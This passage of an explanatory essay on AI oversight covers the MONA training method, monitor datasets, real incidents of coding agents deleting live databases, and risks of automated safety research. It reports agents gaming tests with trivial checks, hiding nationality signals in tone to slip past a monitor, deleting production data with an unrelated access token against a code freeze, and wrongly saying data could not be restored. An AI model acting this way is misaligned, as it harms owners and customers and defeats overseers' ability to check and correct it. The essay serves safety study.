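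EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports a promising result on a simpler version of this problem. Researchers trained language models to answer as accurately as they could when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to use an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". A simple anomaly detector, without labels for the two behaviours, distinguished them with an average AUC of 0.95, and close to 0.99 for models that had learned the difference strongly. But these models had been trained to switch between two fixed ways of answering, and a plan that fools a camera might not leave such a clear difference inside a model.

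*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the ambiguity that makes the human simulator possible. It studies cases where a shortcut gives the right answer in every training example, so no one can tell from the data whether a model has learned the shortcut or the intended rule. The paper therefore proposes learning a set of concepts instead of relying on one.

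METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) is more realistic than the simulated vault. It contains 10,919 labelled records, from 21 models, of AI agents doing software and research tasks, and METR has made 7,179 of them public. Developers can use the records to measure how accurately their monitors detect bad behaviour. The dataset is a better test of monitors for today's coding agents than Roger and colleagues' datasets, but it covers only behaviour that people could label, so it is less like the diamond problem, where people can't tell what happened.

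### Rewarding steps instead of outcomes

Developers could instead avoid training systems on outcomes that they can't check. MONA, the method that rewards an agent for how useful an overseer expects each step to be, works in this way. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, an action gets credit for everything that follows:

credit for an action = reward now + rewards from all later steps

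MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's judgement, made without seeing what the action leads to:

credit for an action = reward now + overseer's approval of the action

An agent trained this way can still carry out a long plan if the overseer can see why each step helps. But it gains nothing from blocking a camera now to collect a reward later, unless the overseer approves of blocking the camera.

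Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a small simulated world, usually a 4-by-4 grid. An agent has to push a box into a hole watched by a camera, and the task ends when the camera detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent gets 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. Suppose the agent can push one box in after 8 steps, which earns it 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. If it instead spends 20 steps blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole, it earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80.

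Agents trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. In another run, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. They calculated the approval used in MONA training from how useful each action would be to an agent that behaved as intended. When they added random errors to this approval, the agent had to consider more future rewards to do the task well, which made it more likely to learn to block the camera. Even with large errors, a middle setting for how far ahead the agent looked still worked, but developers wouldn't know which setting to choose if they didn't know how the agent might cheat.

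The other two experiments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. An overseer checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. Asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The ordinary agent had the higher score in training, but the MONA agent did better on hidden tests.

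In the last experiment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected each application using only its summary. The researchers had invented the data so that Welsh applicants should always be accepted and English ones always rejected, while an applicant's income and expenses gave the "right" answer only 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality was

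(0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × −1) = 0.4

The ordinary agent scored higher than this. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English, and a monitor that looked for references to nationality did not detect this. Changing only the nationality on an application often changed the decision. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not change its decisions. The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the hidden signals, because they also appeared when the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality.

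These experiments show that MONA can prevent cheating that the overseer can't detect, but they were small and designed to make such cheating attractive. In the programming experiment, the researchers had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at the problems for training to improve it.

### What MONA gives up

MONA's main drawback is that it misses some good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it could find the best possible strategy if the overseer had perfect foresight, and that it would do at least as well as an expert if the approval accurately reflected how things would turn out with the expert in charge. Real overseers have neither kind of foresight, so ordinary training will generally score higher where the score can be trusted. In the loan experiment, the designers wanted the lower score because the extra points came from discrimination.

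Approval also has to come before the outcome. When the researchers based approval on what a separate, fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary, the agent again learned to signal nationality through its tone. A similar problem could affect the shopping chatbots in *RLHS*. They improved when their ratings came after a simulated purchase, but such ratings can also reward a longer scheme that makes the consequences look good. Farquhar and colleagues think approval in advance will be safer for very capable systems, and that other methods should deal with flattery.

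MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. An agent could write a program that contains the expected answer to each test, or persuade the overseer that a bad action is good. Developers therefore have to divide the work into steps small enough for an overseer to judge.

For the AI systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring instead of MONA. They would consider MONA earlier if even rare hidden failures were unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. An owner who used MONA to guard the diamond would have to give up any plan too complicated for an overseer to approve. Christiano and colleagues also considered avoiding such plans, but worried that if the plans worked very well, someone would build a system that used them anyway.

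### Opening the vault

A sceptic might reply that the owner can open the vault and ask a jeweller to look at the stone. For a diamond, this seems right today. It is hard to make a fake that fools an expert, the jeweller doesn't rely on the system's cameras or computers, and no current guard system is likely to overpower the jeweller and write a false report.

Checks like this can be cheap even for a large business. Suppose a company has 1,000 vaults and opens a random 5% of them each month. If the system has let thieves empty 60 vaults and hidden the thefts, the chance of finding at least one is

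1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The company doesn't need to understand how the system hid the thefts, as long as it chooses which vaults to check in a way the system can't predict or influence. If thieves have emptied just one vault, the company has only a 5% chance of checking it that month, so a company with one especially valuable diamond should check that diamond's vault every time.

The same reply works for many outcomes that are physical, soon visible and easy for outsiders to check. Roger and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a power plant. It might hack the electricity meters, or buy electricity and resell it instead of generating any. The owners could compare its reports with the plant's fuel use and with meters the grid operator controls. Similarly, a company can test a bank balance by trying to spend the money.

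It works less well for software, because the system may be able to change the test, the log and the program on the same computer. Coding agents already exploit their tests, as the previous cases showed, and faking a test result may take one line of code. Developers can run hidden tests on a separate machine, but these catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

Independent checks are even weaker when the measurement is a person's opinion. Asking more users of a flattering chatbot whether they like its advice is like adding cameras that all use the same recorder, since the flattery can influence every answer. No one can quickly check whether a thirty-year investment was wise, either. Roger and colleagues expect overseers will usually have to judge an action within about a week, so even perfect detection of tampering would not show them the outcome they care about.

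## Deleted databases and automated safety research: actions that cannot be undone

When an AI agent deletes a company's live database, the result appears quickly, is easy to trace to the agent and is hard to hide. This gives the owner clear evidence of a mistake, but the data may be impossible to recover.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software companies, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. The project was under a freeze meant to prevent any changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reports. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back. He recovered the data himself. Replit began to separate test databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's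 chief executive also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV (2025).

An incident in April 2026 did more damage. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a test version of the software when it found that some login details did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, looked for an access token that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave full access to the company's account with Railway, which hosted its data. The agent used it to delete the volume, which held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

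The volume's backups seemed to have been deleted with it, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the data by Monday, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), but this was too late to help Saturday's customers.

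Before the PocketOS case, Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, which programs use, deleted volumes immediately. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a volume through the API, and Railway's staff replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent (*Postgress volume lost* (2026)). Nothing suggests that an AI agent was involved in that earlier deletion. After the PocketOS case, Railway added the 48-hour delay to the API (*Undoable volume deletes* (2026)).

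Other losses have been harder to reverse. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes a developer who connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure, using a scratch copy that it empties first. The agent had named the live database as the scratch copy, so the command reset all 22 tables. Backups restored only part of the data. In October 2026 an agent reportedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish television programme weeks before its release. The backup had failed, and the producers had to edit the season again from the raw footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor" rather than the AI.

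In these cases, the system around an action determined whether people could undo it. Railway's users could reverse a deletion made on its website, but apparently not the same deletion made through its API. Someone asked to approve the command that emptied the 22 tables might well have agreed, because comparing two databases sounds harmless.

### The low-stakes setting

In 2021 Paul Christiano described when people can tolerate an AI system's mistakes. In a low-stakes setting, no small group of decisions matters much, and only the system's average behaviour over a long period does. Developers can then let the system act and retrain it on the results. It may do badly for a while on an unfamiliar kind of task, but they can correct it before much harm accumulates.

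Christiano stated the goal as a limit on how much worse the system does than one that behaves as people intend. Over T decisions, the total shortfall should be at most roughly

ρ × k × √T

Here ρ is the largest difference that one decision can make, including its lasting effects, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results. So ρ × k is the most damage the system can do before developers can correct it.

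Suppose a system approves small refunds, one decision can waste at most €10, and developers retrain it after every 100 decisions. The system can then waste at most €1,000 before they correct it. Over a million decisions, the formula gives a shortfall of about €1 million, or €1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the shortfall per decision falls to 10 cents, because the total grows more slowly than the number of decisions. If a single decision could bankrupt the company, ρ would be so large that the limit would be too high to be useful.

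Researchers have proved this kind of limit for simple learning systems but not for neural networks, though Christiano expected them to behave similarly. The argument also assumes that the system can't quickly take control of its own training or of important resources, which Christiano did not think was true of the world in general. He used the low-stakes setting to separate the problem of finding a good measure of success from the problem of preventing disasters.

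Even when every decision is small, people need to be able to tell good results from bad ones. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. An AI system could still cause great harm there if nobody understood what the steps added up to. The flattering chatbot is a mild example, because no single compliment did much damage and users kept rating the conversations highly.

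### Fifty safe actions

A good record can't show that a setting is low-stakes. Suppose each of an agent's actions carries a 1% risk of disaster, independently of the others. The chance that it completes 50 actions safely is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60.5%

An agent this dangerous will therefore usually have a perfect record after 50 actions. The table compares it with an agent that never causes a disaster, assuming that its owner starts out thinking the two equally likely:

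| Safe actions in a row | Chance of this record for the dangerous agent | Owner's belief that the agent is safe | Chance that the dangerous agent causes a disaster first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.5% | 62% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 73% | 63.4% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 95% | 95.1% |

To become 95% confident, the owner has to run a test that would almost certainly cause the disaster if the agent were dangerous. This test works well when failures are easy to reverse, because the owner learns that the agent is dangerous from the first failure and can undo the damage. Otherwise, the owner has to estimate the risk another way, such as by testing the agent on a copy of the database.

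### Asking for help before acting

Most theories of learning by trial and error assume that the learner can recover from any mistake. Under these theories, a learner succeeds if its average error falls towards zero. A learner that makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million is doing well by this standard, because its error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%. But if any of those mistakes could be fatal, a falling error rate is not enough to make the learner safe.

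Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, set a stricter goal. They define a catastrophe as any harm that nobody can repair, which includes a serious medical error as well as a disaster for society. If μ₁ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on the first step, μ₂ the chance on the second, and so on, the chance of avoiding it altogether is

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

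To keep the total risk below 5% over 1,000 steps, the risk on a typical step has to be below about 1 in 20,000. An agent can't measure such a risk by watching what happens, because it sees only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely one was. In this model the agent therefore learns nothing from its results and can learn only by asking a mentor what to do, which brings the approach closer to process-based evaluation.

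The agent needs some way of applying the mentor's advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

loss of safety from reusing the advice ≤ L × distance between the two situations

L is a fixed number, which the agent doesn't need to know. Even with this assumption, asking for help provably doesn't always work. In the worst case, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided one.

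The result is better if the mentor follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case. With it, as the number of steps grows, the agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero. In a follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone if the situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help.

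The PocketOS deletion shows the harm that misjudging similarity can do. The commands for deleting a test volume and a live one look almost identical, but their consequences are very different. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test version. An agent's account of its own reasons isn't strong evidence, but if this one is right, the agent didn't ask before deleting because the situation seemed familiar.

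The guarantee also makes the agent only about as safe as its mentor, and it requires a mentor who can answer. A database engineer can tell an agent not to delete a volume, but it is less clear who could say whether a system more capable than any person is safe to release.

### When AI systems assess the safety of their successors

Some researchers hope to use AI agents for much of the work of making later systems safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain how this could go wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

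In one plan for automated safety research, people and the current generation of agents study the next generation. They combine their findings into a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If that probability is high enough, the developer puts the new agent to work, and it helps to assess its own successor.

Nobody can check this assessment directly before relying on it, because developers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it does. They have to use indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it shows about the new system. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning one that has no clear standard of success and that humans judge in systematically flawed ways.

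Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the errors that human reviewers miss. They may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. Later safety arguments might use ideas that no person can follow.

Even if every individual study is sound, people may combine them badly. Suppose ten studies each find evidence that is twice as likely if the new agent is safe as if it isn't. If the studies are independent and the starting odds are even, the chance that the agent is unsafe falls to

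1 / (1 + 2¹⁰) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose that all ten rely on one theory of how such agents behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that the results themselves don't help to show whether it is wrong. If it is, the studies are worthless and the risk is still 50%. The overall risk is then

(0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 50%) ≈ 5.1%

This is about fifty times higher, and a thousand more studies based on the same theory would not bring it below 5%. The theory plays the same role as the shared recorder in the diamond vault. Bowkis and colleagues expect such connections to be more common in automated research, because agents with the same training share many weaknesses. Agents can also produce far more studies than people can examine for hidden connections.

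Other sciences have recovered from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. That mistake did no great harm while it lasted, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. The risk also builds up with each generation of AI systems. If each generation's assessment has a 5% chance of being badly wrong, the chance of at least one such error in ten generations is about 40%. A system released by mistake would also help to write the next assessment.

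This argument is weaker for systems that can't do lasting damage. OpenAI withdrew the update that made its model flatter users within days, so a wrong judgement about a model's behaviour isn't always final. The argument is much stronger if a system could resist being withdrawn, or could behave well until it had enough power to cause a disaster.

### The more hopeful case

Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at automating safety research, because much of it resembles biology or physics. Researchers can propose an explanation, predict what an experiment will show, and run the experiment. People have a good record of judging such work, and companies have strong commercial reasons to learn how to judge it when AI systems do it. The agents that Anthropic assigned to study small models' failures were already doing this kind of research, and scores and hidden tests checked their work.

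Some safety research cannot be checked this way. People mostly have to judge a broad strategy, or a theory of how a future system might behave, by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy, where disagreements can last for centuries. Carlsmith proposes automating the testable work first and using it to improve the methods for judging the rest. Many automated researchers could run experiments on which oversight methods catch errors, how behaviour on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, and how to read a model's internal calculations.

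The aim at this stage is only to match the best human researchers, which should be easier than making a superintelligence safe. Carlsmith still thinks the plan could fail if people can't evaluate the work well enough, if agents deliberately undermine it, or if developers don't give it enough time and money.

Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. Both think that experiments can improve the tools, and Carlsmith accepts that someone still has to combine the evidence into a judgement about risk. The case for optimism seems strong for research on small models, where a failed method does little harm and researchers can try again. But even after success there, someone must still judge the risk from a much more capable system, and Bowkis and colleagues expect the dangerous errors in that judgement. They suggest measuring how well agents make such judgements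 on finished research projects that the agents haven't seen, or on problems that experts can mark but the supervisors can't.

### Making more actions reversible

For today's agents, the simplest protection is to give people more time to notice mistakes. A 48-hour delay would have been ample for PocketOS, because Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion. It wouldn't help if an agent slightly corrupted a few records each day and nobody noticed for a month. Older backups could help, if the agent can't delete them and somebody has tested that they work. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway now also delays the deletion of backups.

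Requiring approval before irreversible steps should be practical because such steps are rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents using its models and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a person would have to check about eight actions in a job of 1,000. But Claude classified the actions from limited information, and some may have been simulated. People also tend to stop checking. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users interrupted the agent more often, but interrupting is of little use when a deletion takes only nine seconds.

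Agents could also stop on their own when they lack information or permission. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Designing for Doubt* that common tests of agents discourage this. Some give zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. The paper tests a system that blocks an agent's next action if a required detail is missing, if the agent can't confirm something it is relying on, or if nobody has authorised the step. In 144 scenarios, it blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions and scored 75–92% for usability when the action was authorised. Missing about one hazard in ten is too often when an action can't be undone, so the system would also need a delay or a backup.

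Crane argues that written instructions aren't enough either, because the agent deleted the database even though PocketOS's own rules told it not to run destructive commands. Crane wants hosts to require a confirmation that an agent can't give by itself, such as a reply to a text message, and to issue tokens that work for only one purpose. The agent could not have deleted the database with a token limited to web addresses.

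Tight limits on each action reduce ρ in Christiano's formula, and frequent checks reduce k. If an agent can spend at most €1,000 a day and someone checks its accounts every week, it can lose at most €7,000 between checks. A thousand copies with the same fault could lose €7 million, so the company also needs a limit on their combined spending. Developers could restrict automated safety researchers in a similar way, by letting them experiment on small, isolated models but not release new ones.
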